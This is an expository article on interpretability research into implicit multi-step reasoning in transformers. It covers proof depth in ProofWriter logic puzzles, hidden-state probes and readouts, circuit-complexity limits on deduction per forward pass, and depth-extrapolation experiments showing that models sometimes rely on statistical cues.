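# Probing hidden states for how many deduction steps a language model has completed

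## Proof depth, transformer layers and probes

Probing for deduction steps means using the numbers inside a language model to find out which conclusions of a logical argument the model has already reached and how many steps each one required. A language model is a program that predicts the next piece of a text. Given a few facts, a few rules and a possible conclusion, it can answer "true" or "false" immediately, without writing out any reasoning. If the conclusion depends on five successive inferences and the model answers correctly for the right reason, it has carried out those inferences, or something equivalent, before producing a word.

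In *Opening the Black Box*, a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026) call this implicit reasoning, in contrast to a chain of thought, in which the model writes out its intermediate steps as text. They interpret the evidence as showing that a transformer (the kind of network behind almost every current language model) computes intermediate results layer by layer. That suggests that the first inferences occur in early layers and deeper ones in later layers. Testing this requires defining what makes an inference "deeper" and what it means for a layer to hold one.

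### The Fiona puzzle

Zhong, He and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Think with DAGs*, work through a puzzle from ProofWriter, a dataset of small logic problems in English. The puzzle gives the traits of four people and nine rules, and asks whether one of the four, Fiona, is nice. Fiona is listed only as cold and kind. Five of the rules matter for her: cold people are green; green people are young; anyone green and young is smart; smart people are red; anyone green and red is nice.

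Fiona is nice, but proving it takes five steps. She is cold, so she is green, and being green makes her young. Because she is green and young, she is smart, and being smart makes her red. Because she is green and red, she is nice. The proof doesn't use the fact that she is kind. The other four rules add nothing new about her, and two of them start from her being nice, which is what we are trying to prove.

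A fact is a statement given as true in the theory, such as "Fiona is cold". A rule is a statement that certain premises imply a conclusion. A derived conclusion is one that follows from the facts by applying rules. All the rules in this puzzle are Horn clauses, which have the form "if A1 and A2 and … and An, then B", with one conclusion and no "or". A rule containing "someone" stands for four plain Horn clauses, each with a different person's name in place of "someone".

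Horn clauses are convenient because a mechanical procedure, forward chaining, finds everything that follows from them. Each round applies every rule whose premises are all known and adds the conclusions to the known statements. The procedure stops when a round adds nothing new.

A proof graph represents each statement in a proof as a node, with an arrow from every premise to each conclusion it supports. It is a directed acyclic graph (DAG) because following the arrows never leads back to the same statement. The graph of Fiona's proof has six nodes and seven arrows. It is not a simple chain, because three arrows leave "Fiona is green", one each to "Fiona is young", "Fiona is smart" and "Fiona is nice".

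### Counting proof depth

Proof depth is the number of successive rule applications that a conclusion needs, starting from the stated facts. Vompa and Tammet (2026), in *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers*, measure it by running forward chaining and noting the round in which a statement first appears. Stated facts get 0. For any other provable statement B, this amounts to

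proof depth of B = 1 + the minimum, over all rules that conclude B, of the largest proof depth among that rule's premises.

A rule can apply only once all its premises are available. If several rules yield the same fact, B uses the one that yields it first. For example, "Fiona is nice" requires that Fiona is green, which is derived in round 1, and that she is red, which is derived in round 4, so it is derived in round 5.

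Zhong and colleagues instead count back from the final answer, measuring the longest path to it from each statement in the finished proof graph. They subtract this length from the largest such distance in the graph, so that the result rises towards the answer. They considered using the shortest path but rejected it.

| Statement | Forward-chaining round | Longest path to the answer | Shortest path to the answer |
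|---|---|---|---|
| Fiona is cold | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| Fiona is green | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Fiona is young | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Fiona is smart | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Fiona is red | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Fiona is nice | 5 | 0 | 0 |

"Fiona is green" shows why they rejected the shortest path. An arrow runs from green to nice, so the shortest path has length 1. But the rule for nice also requires red, which is at the end of a chain that starts from green. The longest path, through young, smart and red, has length 4, and subtracting that from 5 gives green a proof depth of 1, the same as its forward-chaining round. The same kind of subtraction with shortest paths puts the facts in the wrong order. Young gets 0, cold and smart get 1, and green and red get 2, so young would come before green even though it follows from green.

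For Fiona, the longest-path count and the forward-chaining round agree on every statement, but they can differ. *ProofWriter* (Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark, 2020), the paper that introduced the dataset, gives an example in which Charlie is blue, therefore kind, and therefore young. Charlie is also big, as a stated fact, and big and young people are quiet. "Charlie is big" needs no inference, so its forward-chaining round is 0. But its longest-path count is 2, because it sits one step from the answer in a graph whose longest path is 3. A predictor that correctly outputs this 2 has picked up the statement's place in the proof of one particular query, rather than how much deduction the statement took.

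Proof depth also does not depend on a sentence's wording. In the Fiona puzzle, "Erin is nice" takes one round, "Dave is nice" two, "Gary is nice" three and "Fiona is nice" five. The same nine rules apply in each case, and the depths differ because the facts about each person differ.

### RuleTaker and ProofWriter

Much of the work on this question uses two related datasets. Clark, Tafjord and Richardson (2020) built the earlier one, RuleTaker, in *Transformers as Soft Reasoners over Language* to test whether transformers could learn to apply rules written in English without first translating them into a formal language. A program generates a random theory of 1 to 16 facts and 1 to 9 rules, derives everything that follows, and picks questions from the results. Templates then turn the logic into English. Some theories concern only traits, while others add relations such as chasing or eating.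 Half of the theories contain "not", which takes them beyond plain Horn clauses.

RuleTaker has five datasets of 100,000 examples each, with maximum proof depths of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 5. At proof depth 0, the model only has to look up a stated fact. For each theory, the program picks a true question at every proof depth up to the maximum, along with false questions, so that the two labels are equally common and random guessing scores 50%.

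The labels assume a closed world, in which whatever does not follow from the theory counts as false. Tafjord and colleagues kept that version in ProofWriter, with some repairs to the handling of negation, and added an open-world version with a third label, "unknown". They also supplied the proofs as graphs. The questions still stop at proof depth 5, although some of the theories have implications as deep as 10. Some questions have over 3,000 proofs. The path length depends on which proof one chooses, but the forward-chaining round does not.

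Some queries have no proof. For example, the puzzle does not state "Dave is kind", and no rule concludes that anybody is kind. ProofWriter labels this query "false" in a closed world and "unknown" in an open one. The query does not appear in any round of forward chaining and has no proof path to measure, so any number for its difficulty needs a separate definition.

Clark and colleagues search backwards from the query for support and record how far the search gets before it fails. For "Dave is kind" it fails immediately. Vompa and Tammet instead count the rounds until forward chaining derives nothing new, which is five in this puzzle because Fiona's niceness is derived last. The same query is therefore either trivial or as hard as anything in the theory, depending on which search is used. Tafjord and colleagues mark such queries "N/A" in their breakdown of results, which leaves about 8,000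 of the 20,000 questions in their hardest test set without a number.

The choice of definition also affects training. Vompa and Tammet found that when they balanced random problems by backward search, forward chaining on the unprovable ones tended to finish early. A model could then use the problem's size as a hint about the answer without following any rule, so they changed the definition to remove the hint.

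### Layers and hidden states

A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps one long list of numbers, a vector, for each. The layers update these vectors one after another. The vector for a token after a given layer is its hidden state at that layer. Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), in *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?*, write the update as

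h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + f(h(ℓ−1)),

where h(ℓ) is the hidden state after layer ℓ and f is the work that layer ℓ does. Each layer adds to what is there and does not overwrite it. A result from layer 3 can therefore still be present at layer 30, unless something in between cancels it, and finding a conclusion at a late layer does not show that the model derived it there. The layer at which it first becomes detectable is the more telling number.

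Inside a layer, attention moves information between tokens. For each token, it computes weights over the other tokens and adds in a weighted average of their content. *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024) defines one attention unit as softmax(QKᵀ)V. Q and K are versions of the hidden states, and how well they match determines the weights. Softmax turns the matches into positive weights that add up to 1, and V is the content to average. A second part of the layer, the feed-forward network, then processes each token separately.

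Deriving "Fiona is green" requires combining a fact in one sentence with a rule in another, and only attention can do that. In Vompa and Tammet's sketch of how a single inference might work, attention checks whether a rule's premises hold elsewhere in the text, and the feed-forward network marks the conclusion as proven at the conclusion's position, where later layers can use it. A layer processes all tokens at the same time, so it could apply many rules in parallel, but in this sketch it could not apply two rules when one needs the other's result.

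A forward pass is one run of the input through all the model's layers. At the end of the pass, the output layer turns the last token's hidden state into probabilities for the next token. Because the model must produce a direct answer of "true" or "false" in a single forward pass, and the number of layers is fixed, how many deduction steps fit in one pass can be studied theoretically.

The choice of which tokens to probe matters because, in most models that generate text, a token receives information only from earlier tokens. The hidden states over the words "Fiona is cold" therefore cannot reflect a rule that comes later in the puzzle, at any layer. Vompa and Tammet avoid this by letting every token of the problem attend to every other. Zhong and colleagues place the statement they want to examine after the full theory, so its hidden states can reflect all the rules.

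### Probes and readouts

A probe is a small predictor that researchers train on a model's hidden states while keeping the model frozen. To probe for proof depth, they run many theories through the model, collect the hidden states for particular statements at one layer, and train the probe to predict the statements' known proof depths. They then test it on theories that weren't in the training data, and repeat the process at the next layer. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each entry of the hidden state by a weight and adds up the results.

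Probes are deliberately kept small because a large enough predictor could take the bare facts and rules from the hidden states and do the deduction itself, in which case its success would be little evidence about the model. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) gives the usual argument for small probes: if a low-capacity probe predicts a variable accurately, that is evidence that the hidden states encode the variable in an easily accessible form. This doesn't show that the model uses the variable. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) describes linear probes as a test of whether information is present, regardless of use. A low score may mean that the information is missing, or just that it is in a form that a weighted sum cannot extract. A high score means little without a control, such as the score of the same kind of probe on the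 statement alone, with the theory left out.

A readout feeds the hidden state at an intermediate layer directly into the model's own output layer, so it needs no new predictor. The simplest form is called the logit lens. In the notation of Curth and colleagues, the readout at layer ℓ is softmax(W·LN(h(ℓ))), where h(ℓ) is the hidden state at that layer, LN is the model's final rescaling step, and W is the matrix that converts a hidden state into a score for each word in the model's vocabulary. The result is the answer the model would give if it stopped at that layer.

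Readouts are stricter than probes in one respect, because they only detect information in the format the output layer uses, and a middle layer may well hold a conclusion in another format. To correct for this, the tuned lens trains a small translation for each layer, and Vompa and Tammet rotate the hidden states to align with the output layer before reading them. Curth and colleagues use the plain logit lens because they want to know how close each layer already is to a usable answer.

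### Verdicts, intermediate conclusions and numbers

Three different things can be the target of all this, and it is easy to slide from one to another.

One possible probe target is the final verdict, meaning whether the hidden state at a given layer already indicates that "Fiona is nice" is true. This is the easiest target to decode, but it is the weakest evidence that the model has completed a proof, because a model can also reach the right verdict through a lucky guess or a statistical cue.

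Another target is a particular intermediate conclusion. The probe tests whether a model given the query "Fiona is nice" also represents "Fiona is smart" as true along the way. Vompa and Tammet test for this by applying their readout to every token of the problem and comparing the result with a logic solver's list of what is provable. Of the three targets, this one bears most directly on whether the model went through the steps.

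The last is a number for proof depth, such as 1 for green and 4 for red, which Zhong and colleagues train their probes to recover. Suppose that a probe at layer 20 returns 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 for Fiona's six statements. Even this perfect score wouldn't show whether the model worked out "green" before "red", or whether it worked them out at different layers. It also wouldn't show whether the model treats the statements as true, since rough information about which traits come before which others in the chain might be enough to rank them. The evidence about order is a shift across layers, with shallow statements recoverable at early layers and deep ones only at later layers. Zhong and colleagues report such a shift.

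### What the candidate patterns predict for Fiona

If each layer performs one round of forward chaining, green becomes available at some layer, young at the next, and smart, red and nice, in that order, at the three after that. The starting layer is unknown because a model may need several layers to parse the sentences, so the prediction concerns order and spacing. Nice should never precede red, and the whole proof needs at least five layers. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) reports roughly this pattern in models trained on chains of look-ups, based on experiments that disturbed hidden states to see at which layers each link mattered.

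Rule composition produces a doubling pattern. The model joins rules to each other before applying them to any facts, so "cold people are green" and "green people are young" combine into "cold people are young". Composed rules can combine again, covering two steps, then four, then eight. Sanford and colleagues prove that for a simple kind of chain, the number of layers a transformer needs grows only with the logarithm of the chain's length. In the ideal case, where one round can replace all of a rule's premises at once, the model can derive from the stated fact that Fiona is cold that she is green and young after the first round of composition, smart and red after the second, and nice after the third.

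But the model doesn't need those intermediate conclusions. By the third round it could have composed the rule "cold people are nice" and applied it to Fiona without ever marking her as smart or red. Vompa and Tammet point out that compressing "A implies B" and "B implies C" into "A implies C" does not make B provable along the way. If the model composes rules like this, a search for "Fiona is red" could find nothing even though the model reasoned correctly, while a decoded verdict would still appear when expected.

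The difference between five layers and three is small in a model with forty. It would be ten against four at proof depth 10 and thirty-two against five at depth 32, but ProofWriter's questions stop at depth 5. On short proofs, whether the conclusions appear one at a time, in pairs, or not at all may be a better guide than the total number of layers.

The remaining possibility is that the conclusions do not become readable in the order of the proof. All five might become readable at the same layer, perhaps because that is where the hidden states take on a format the probe can use, or the later conclusions might become readable first. *Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports this reversed order in Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, on questions that chain together four real-world facts. On average, the final answer was decodable at the last token from about layer 4,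 while the first intermediate link was decodable at the token naming the subject of the question only from between layers 5 and 6.

They attribute the inversion to recall of facts the model learned in training, since knowledge about the far end of the chain can surface before knowledge about the near end. The model learned nothing about Fiona in training, so if "nice" turned up before "green" in her case, the likelier explanation would be a cue in the puzzle itself. For example, in the random problems that Vompa and Tammet started from, the number of times a query's symbol occurred in the problem had a correlation of 0.43 with whether the query was provable, before they corrected for it. A model relying on that count could settle on "true" in an early layer without having derived "green", "young", "smart" or "red".

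## Theory: how many deduction steps fit in one forward pass

A transformer with 32 layers runs the same 32 layers on a ten-sentence puzzle and a thousand-sentence one, though each layer does more work in parallel on the longer puzzle. An ordinary program can check a Horn-clause query in time proportional to the size of the theory, as long as it can take the steps one after another. The total work is therefore modest, but a transformer may not have enough sequential steps to do it.

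### Shallow circuits and Horn clauses

*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) made this precise by translating transformers into circuits of threshold gates. A threshold gate counts how many of its inputs are 1 and compares the count with a fixed number. TC⁰ is the class of problems that such circuits can solve when the number of levels stays fixed as the input gets longer and the number of gates grows at most polynomially with input length.

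A transformer with a fixed number of layers can provably solve only problems in TC⁰ if, for an input of n tokens, every number inside it has on the order of log n bits. That is enough bits to identify any position in the text, but not enough to pack the whole text into one vector. Roughly, each layer becomes a fixed number of gate levels in a circuit, so a longer input makes the circuit wider but not deeper. Extra precision doesn't help much, and *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) proves the same limit even with far more bits per number than anyone could use in practice.

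Horn satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether a set of Horn clauses can all be true together, probably lies outside TC⁰. Provability reduces to this problem, since "Fiona is nice" follows from her puzzle exactly when adding "Fiona is not nice" makes the puzzle contradictory. Horn satisfiability is P-complete, which means that it is in P, the class of problems an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, and that any other problem in P can be translated into it with little computation.

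If a fixed-layer transformer could decide every Horn query, TC⁰ would contain all of P, and a fixed number of parallel steps could replace any polynomial-time computation, however sequential it looks. Merrill and Sabharwal's conclusion about Horn clauses depends on the assumption that TC⁰ ≠ P, which is a standard conjecture but has not been proved.

### Why single-premise chains are easier

If every rule has just one premise, the theory is a directed graph, with an arrow from A to B for each rule "if A then B". A query is provable exactly when a path leads to it from a stated fact. Under similar conjectures, still no fixed number of layers is enough for graphs of every size. But Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, prove that a number of layers that grows with the logarithm of the number of nodes is enough.

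Their transformer keeps a table B with one entry for each pair of nodes. B_ℓ(i, j) is true if a path of at most 2^ℓ arrows leads from i to j. To double the reach, the model looks for a halfway node k:

B_(ℓ+1)(i, j) is true if, for some k, both B_ℓ(i, k) and B_ℓ(k, j) are true.

Each doubling takes two layers. With the set-up and the final look-up, the total for n nodes is 18 + 2⌈log₂ n⌉ layers, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. A 32-layer model could handle up to 128 nodes, and an 80-layer model up to about 2.1 billion. However, the construction needs n³ blank tokens to hold the halfway checks. For 128 nodes that is already about 2 million, so nobody could run the larger case.

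The answer changes when rules can have several premises, as in Horn clauses. In the 2025 paper, Merrill and Sabharwal note that even a layer count growing as a power of the logarithm of the input length can't handle Horn clauses in general, unless P equals NC, the class of problems that many parallel processors can solve in polylogarithmic time. Extra width doesn't substitute for layers either, because a model with a fixed number of layers remains in TC⁰ even if the size of its vectors or the number of blank tokens grows polynomially.

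### From A to E, scan by scan

Vompa and Tammet express the contrast as two laws for λ(δ), the minimum number of layers at proof depth δ. They assume that one layer can scan the whole problem once and then act in parallel on everything it found.

Under forward chaining, any rule that proves a statement of proof depth δ has at least one premise of proof depth δ − 1 or more. If the model can't derive that premise before layer δ − 1, it can't derive the conclusion before layer δ. Facts are available at layer 0, so the earliest layer at which the model can derive a statement of proof depth δ is λ(δ) = δ.

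Each scan can double the number of consecutive original rules that a composed rule covers, up to 2^s after s scans. Covering a chain of δ rules requires 2^s ≥ δ, so the minimum number of scans is λ(δ) = ⌈log₂ δ⌉.

Their worked example has the fact A, the rules A→B, B→C, C→D and D→E, and the query E, which has proof depth 4.

| Scan | Newly proven by forward chaining | New rules from rule composition |
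|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | A→C, B→D, C→E |
| 2 | C | A→E, A→D, B→E |
| 3 | D | none needed |
| 4 | E | none needed |

In the first scan of forward chaining, the model can't apply three of the four rules because it doesn't have their premises yet, whereas composition uses all four at once. In the second scan, composition joins A→C to C→E to get A→E, and applying that to the fact A proves E. Some of the work is unnecessary, since this query doesn't need A→D or B→E.

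Vompa and Tammet don't count the final application to A as a separate scan. If it needs its own scan, composition takes three scans here instead of two, which is still fewer than four.

### Predictions for proof depths 1 to 6

Actual constructions also use layers to read the input. *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) hand-constructs weights that make BERT, an early language model from Google, perform forward chaining. The first layer parses the text, and each later layer does one round of chaining. They prove that n layers can handle n − 2 steps, and their 12-layer version solved every problem they gave it up to proof depth 10.

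For composition, a chain of k look-ups takes ⌊log₂ k⌋ + 2 layers in the construction by Sanford and colleagues, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. The table gives the earliest layer at which a conclusion should be decodable, first under the laws alone and then with these overheads added.

| Proof depth | Forward chaining, bare law | Rule composition, bare law | Forward chaining after one parsing layer | Rule composition as in Sanford and colleagues |
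|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 3 | 6 | 4 |
| 6 | 6 | 3 | 7 | 4 |

The 0 means only that a single rule doesn't have to be composed with another. The model still has to match the rule to a fact, so in practice the earliest layer is 1.

The two laws differ most clearly in their spacing. From proof depth 1 to 6, forward chaining adds five layers, one per step. Composition adds only two or three over the same range, so neighbouring proof depths often share a layer.

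The base of the logarithm relating layers to steps can vary with the order of the rules in the text. *Limit Analysis for Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning Tasks* (Tian, Chen and colleagues, 2025) analyses chains of single-premise rules in models where each token sees only earlier tokens. It finds that L attention layers can cover at least 2^(L−1) − 1 steps and at most (3^(L−1) − 1)/2. The first layer links the two symbols of each rule. In each later layer, a token can always join its stretch of the chain to one neighbouring stretch, which doubles the length covered. If the rules come in a favourable order, it can join stretches on both sides at once, which triples the length.

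With three layers, the limits are 3 and 4 steps. The trained three-layer model had 100% accuracy on 3-step problems, 46.1% on 4-step problems and 25.1% on 5-step problems. On the 4-step problems, it scored about 90% when the third rule of the chain came after the second and fourth in the text, and about 20% otherwise. Two puzzles with the same proof depth can therefore need different numbers of layers only because their sentences are ordered differently, and averaging over shuffled puzzles would blur any pattern across layers.

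*What Structural Inductive Bias Helps Transformers Reason Over Knowledge Graphs?* (2026) states a linear law for chains too, even when every token can attend to every other, which conflicts with the logarithmic constructions. The linear law does hold if a mask restricts each node to its direct neighbours, as in one of the paper's designs, because information then moves exactly one arrow per layer.

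### The cost of composing rules with several premises

Composition seems better than forward chaining only when every rule has a single premise. A composed rule is then a start symbol and an end symbol, so 30 symbols allow at most 900 composed rules. When rules have several premises, a composed rule needs a set of starting symbols, and 30 symbols have about a billion possible sets. Forward chaining needs only one mark per symbol, proven or not, whatever form the rules take.

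The sets also grow quickly. If every rule has two premises, replacing both with the premises of the rules that prove them gives a rule with four premises, and composing these four-premise rules with each other gives rules with sixteen. If each premise of "C and D imply E" has two different rules that prove it, there are four ways to replace both. Vompa and Tammet compare this to planning a database query, where a good order of combination keeps the intermediate results small, but finding the best order is NP-hard.

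This is a worst case. In the Fiona puzzle, working backwards from "anyone green and red is nice" always leads to being cold, so the premises reduce to that one condition.

Results from Vompa and Tammet's trained models partly fit the argument. At proof depth 5, their four-layer models scored 92% when every rule had one premise and 65% when every rule had three. Eight-layer models scored 98% and 90%. Widening the vectors from 128 to 512 numbers raised the four-layer score on three-premise rules from 63% to 72%, but brought no significant gain with eight layers. This would be expected if the four-layer models, which have too few layers for five rounds of forward chaining, compose rules and run out of space in their vectors.

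But two-layer models scored 84% on the single-premise problems, where even composition should need three layers. Some of their accuracy must come from another source, perhaps statistical cues.

### Short proofs and learned solutions

The TC⁰ results have little direct bearing on ProofWriter, because they concern inputs that grow without limit, while ProofWriter's questions go only to proof depth 5. If no question needs more than five rounds of deduction, a circuit needs only enough gate levels for five rounds, so the problem is in TC⁰.

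Some sharper bounds exist, but they also matter mostly for large problems. *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (2024) shows that a single attention layer cannot always compute f(g(x)), where f and g are look-up tables with n entries each, if H(d+1)p < n log n. Here H is the number of attention heads, d the length of the vectors and p the bits per number. Describing f takes n log n bits, which is more than the layer can pass to the token that needs them. With 12 heads, vectors of 768 numbers and 32 bits each, the left side is about 295,000, so the bound applies only to tables with more than 20,000 entries. *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (2024) extends the idea to more layers by showing that a very small model with L + 1 layers can compose L functions in sequence, while a model with L layers must grow polynomially with the input to do the same.

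Transformers also don't always learn the procedures they can express. After building their forward-chaining BERT, Zhang and colleagues trained an ordinary BERT on random problems of proof depth 0 to 6. They generated problems in two ways, either choosing the rules first and working out what was true, or choosing what was true first and fitting rules to it. A model trained on rules-first problems scored 95.5% on new ones at proof depth 6, but 57.3% on truth-first problems. When a model trained on truth-first problems was tested on rules-first ones, accuracy fell to 53.0% at proof depth 2. Forward chaining would have worked on both kinds, so the models had learned something else. They could have used the number of rules as a cue, since a query is more likely to be provable when there are more rules.

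On some tasks, training can find a solution whose layer count grows only logarithmically with input length. In their 2025 paper, Merrill and Sabharwal trained models with 6 to 24 layers to track the running product of a sequence of permutations. The layer count needed for 95% accuracy at length n followed 4.8 log₂ n − 15.8, close to the four layers per doubling of n in their construction. But those models received the correct running product at every token during training, which is much more supervision than a single "true" or "false". On chains of two to four look-ups, *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* found that the required layer count grew linearly with the number of look-ups and the required training data grew exponentially.

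### More layers than forward chaining needs

Vompa and Tammet report the puzzling result that their models needed more layers than forward chaining does. They trained on problems up to proof depth 6, for which forward chaining needs about six layers. On problems with up to 30 symbols, a model needed 16 layers for the kind of problem used in training, and 24 and 48 for two other kinds, to keep its direct answers within one percentage point of its accuracy with written steps at every proof depth up to 6.

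Composition could explain the large amount of computation, but extra width should then have helped as much as extra layers, and adding attention heads did not close the gap. Composition also doesn't explain why intermediate conclusions became easier to read out as layers were added. The paper suggests that the models learn something between the two methods.

The strict criterion accounts for part of the surplus. On the problems that needed 48 layers, accuracy was 85.7% with 8 layers, 96.6% with 16 and 99.3% with 24, so most of the improvement came early.

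Learning probably accounts for more. When Vompa and Tammet applied one layer eight times, it scored 95.9% on these problems, against 89.1% for eight separately trained layers. The advantage disappeared without the feed-forward networks. Both models have the same number of sequential steps, so ordinary training doesn't make full use of eight layers. When they left written proofs out of the training, a 32-layer model scored 61.6% and an 8-layer model scored 65.6%. Extra layers helped here only when the training also included written steps, whereas Pan and colleagues describe layer count as the primary bottleneck for reasoning without such steps.

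Vompa and Tammet also suggest that large models spread a single deduction over several layers, because one attention step may not retrieve all the premises cleanly. Even if the model does forward chaining, a conclusion of proof depth 6 might then not become decodable until layer 20.

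## Behavioural tests: training on shallow proofs and testing on deeper ones

The layer at which a probe can decode a conclusion of proof depth 6 is only interesting if the model derives that conclusion. If the model answers "true" because the puzzle has many rules, it never performs a sixth step, and a probe trained on its hidden states may detect the number of rules instead. Tests based only on answers can show that some models didn't use deduction, though not how a model reached its answers. Researchers usually train a model on short proofs and test it on longer ones. A model that has learned to apply rules repeatedly should manage a few more steps if it has enough layers, whereas a cue that works on short proofs may fail on long ones.

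### RuleTaker

Clark and colleagues ran this test in 2020 with RoBERTa-large, a 24-layer language model from Facebook. They trained one copy on each of the five RuleTaker datasets and tested every copy on questions up to proof depth 5. The model could only answer directly, with "true" or "false". The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Proof depth of the question | Trained on 0 only | Trained up to 1 | Trained up to 2 | Trained up to 3 | Trained up to 5 |
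|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 57.9 | 99.0 | 98.8 | 98.5 | 98.4 |
| 2 | 34.3 | 36.8 | 98.8 | 98.8 | 98.4 |
| 3 | 20.4 | 23.1 | 71.1 | 98.5 | 98.8 |
| 4 | 10.2 | 11.4 | 43.4 | 98.8 | 99.2 |
| 5 | 11.2 | 12.3 | 37.2 | 97.6 | 99.8 |

The copy trained on proofs up to depth 3 lost almost no accuracy at depths 4 and 5. The copy trained up to depth 2 fell to 37.2% at depth 5, so training on proofs one step deeper raised accuracy there by 60 points. The test only goes two steps beyond depth 3, so it doesn't establish that three steps are enough for a transformer to learn the general procedure.

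The scores near 10% are far below the 50% that guessing would give. Clark and colleagues explain that the copy trained on look-ups had learned to treat every statement as false unless the puzzle gives it outright. Most questions at the higher proof depths are about provable statements, so this copy gets nearly all of them wrong. A score at one proof depth therefore depends on a model's default answer as well as its deductions.

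Their other tests make the 97.6% less convincing. They took provable questions and deleted one sentence of the theory at a time. If every proof needs the deleted sentence, the answer should change to "false". A model that scored 99.4% on the intact puzzles changed its answer in only 81% of these cases. In the remaining 3,895 of the 20,549 cases, it still answered "true" although no proof was left.

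The tests also included a few small hand-written rulebases, four of them about electrical circuits. On the hardest of these, the copy trained on proofs up to depth 1 scored 97.5%, and the copy trained up to depth 5 scored 76.7%. Almost all the errors were on statements that are the conclusion of a rule whose premises do not hold. The models seem to have used the existence of a rule with that conclusion as a sign that the statement is true, which works often enough in the random puzzles.

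### ProofWriter: all at once or one step at a time

Tafjord and colleagues compared two ways of producing proofs with T5-11B, a Google model with 11 billion weights. In the all-at-once mode, the model writes the answer before the whole proof, so the answer is a direct answer.

In the iterative mode, the model writes one new conclusion that follows from a single rule. A program adds this conclusion to the theory and runs the model again, until the model writes "None". The program then looks for the query among the conclusions. This is forward chaining with a language model doing each step, and results pass between steps as written text.

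Both models were trained on theories from the datasets that go up to proof depth 3. On closed-world questions at proof depth 5, the all-at-once model answered 72.9% correctly and the iterative model 98.9%. The gap in proof correctness was larger, at 27.4% against 87.8%. The models performed similarly within the training range, and at proof depth 3 the all-at-once model wrote slightly more correct proofs (93.4% against 90.4%).

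The iterative mode extrapolates better, by 26 points on answers and 60 on proofs. But each call to the model needs only one rule application, whatever the proof depth of the query, so there is no reason to expect a five-step deduction in its hidden states. The iterative mode also derives everything that follows from the theory, relevant or not, and each new conclusion makes the input longer.

The all-at-once results are more useful here because they show that the model can give a right answer with a wrong proof. In the open-world version at proof depth 5, the model gave the right answer 93.7% of the time and a correct proof only 35.1% of the time. Tafjord and colleagues then asked the model about each step of its proofs as a separate question. Only 16.4% of its proofs at that depth were both correct and confirmed in this way. A long proof in a compact notation is harder to write than one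 word, which must explain part of the gap. Still, the proofs give little support for expecting to find five steps inside the model, even though its answer accuracy alone would suggest them.

Gontier, Reddy and Pal (2022), in *Does Entity Abstraction Help Generative Transformers Reason?*, trained T5-small, a much smaller model than RoBERTa-large, on the open-world questions up to proof depth 2. It scored 83.7%, 77.3% and 70.0% at proof depths 3, 4 and 5, compared with RoBERTa-large's 71.1%, 43.4% and 37.2% on the closed-world version. The comparison is loose because the two versions differ, but it suggests that the steep drop in RuleTaker was not a general limit on transformers.

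Gontier and colleagues also gave the model labels such as "person" or "attribute" for the words in the puzzle. With one way of adding the labels, accuracy was 81.0% at proof depth 2, which the model had trained on, and 87.4% at depth 4, which it had not. If the model derived each answer step by step, four steps should not be easier than two. A simpler explanation would be that the model used a cue that happens to be more reliable on the deeper questions.

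### Cues that predict the answer

Zhang and colleagues studied such cues directly, using random Horn-clause problems with up to 30 symbols. Their BERT models failed to generalise between rules-first and truth-first problems. Zhang and colleagues attribute this failure to statistics of the problem that correlate with the answer.

The simplest is the number of rules, since adding a rule can make more statements provable but never fewer. Among their rules-first problems, 49.9% of those with 38 rules had a provable query, compared with 92.7% of those with 80 rules. The number of facts works in the same way. A less obvious cue is what they call the branching factor:

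branching factor = (number of facts + total length of all rules) / (number of facts + number of rules),

where the length of a rule is the number of symbols in it. Long rules have more premises to satisfy, so they apply less often, and a high branching factor makes the query less likely to be provable. None of these quantities involves following a single rule.

Together, the number of facts, the branching factor and the number of rules can nearly determine whether a query is provable. Of the rules-first problems with 15 facts, 90.8% had a provable query. This rose to 97.5% if the branching factor was also between 2.65 and 2.75, and to 99.1% if there were also exactly 58 rules.

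To check that BERT used these cues, Zhang and colleagues built a balanced set of rules-first problems, in which the number of rules barely helps predict the answer. At proof depth 6, the ordinary rules-first model scored 95.5% on its usual test but 88.3% on the balanced set. A model trained on the balanced set scored 94.4% there. On truth-first problems at proof depth 6, it scored 68.1%, compared with 57.3% for the ordinary model, so removing this one cue helped but left most of the failure in place.

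Removing every cue this way is impractical. To balance the number of rules up to 80, they had to generate ten times as many problems as they kept, and they estimate that balancing up to 110 would take a hundred times as many. Balancing even the single combination of 15 facts, that branching factor and 58 rules would take at least 55.6 times as many.

Mixing the generators in training doesn't solve it either. A model trained on both kinds of problem scored 95.6% at proof depth 6 on new problems from the mixture. When Zhang and colleagues changed the truth-first generator slightly so that statements had more alternative proofs, accuracy at proof depth 6 fell to 55.2%, while accuracy at proof depth 2 was still 92.5%. This is a problem for anyone who wants to probe for deep steps in a model that has been tested only on the kind of data it was trained on.

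### Matched pairs and written proofs in training

Vompa and Tammet tried to train models that can't rely on these cues, and theirs is the most carefully controlled study of direct answers so far. Their basic model has 8 layers. Its input is symbols instead of English, and each token is labelled as a fact, premise, conclusion or query, so parsing should be easy. They trained it on rules-first problems with up to 30 symbols and proof depth 6. They tested it on problems with up to 60 symbols and proof depth 12, including truth-first problems and a variant with more cycles among the rules.

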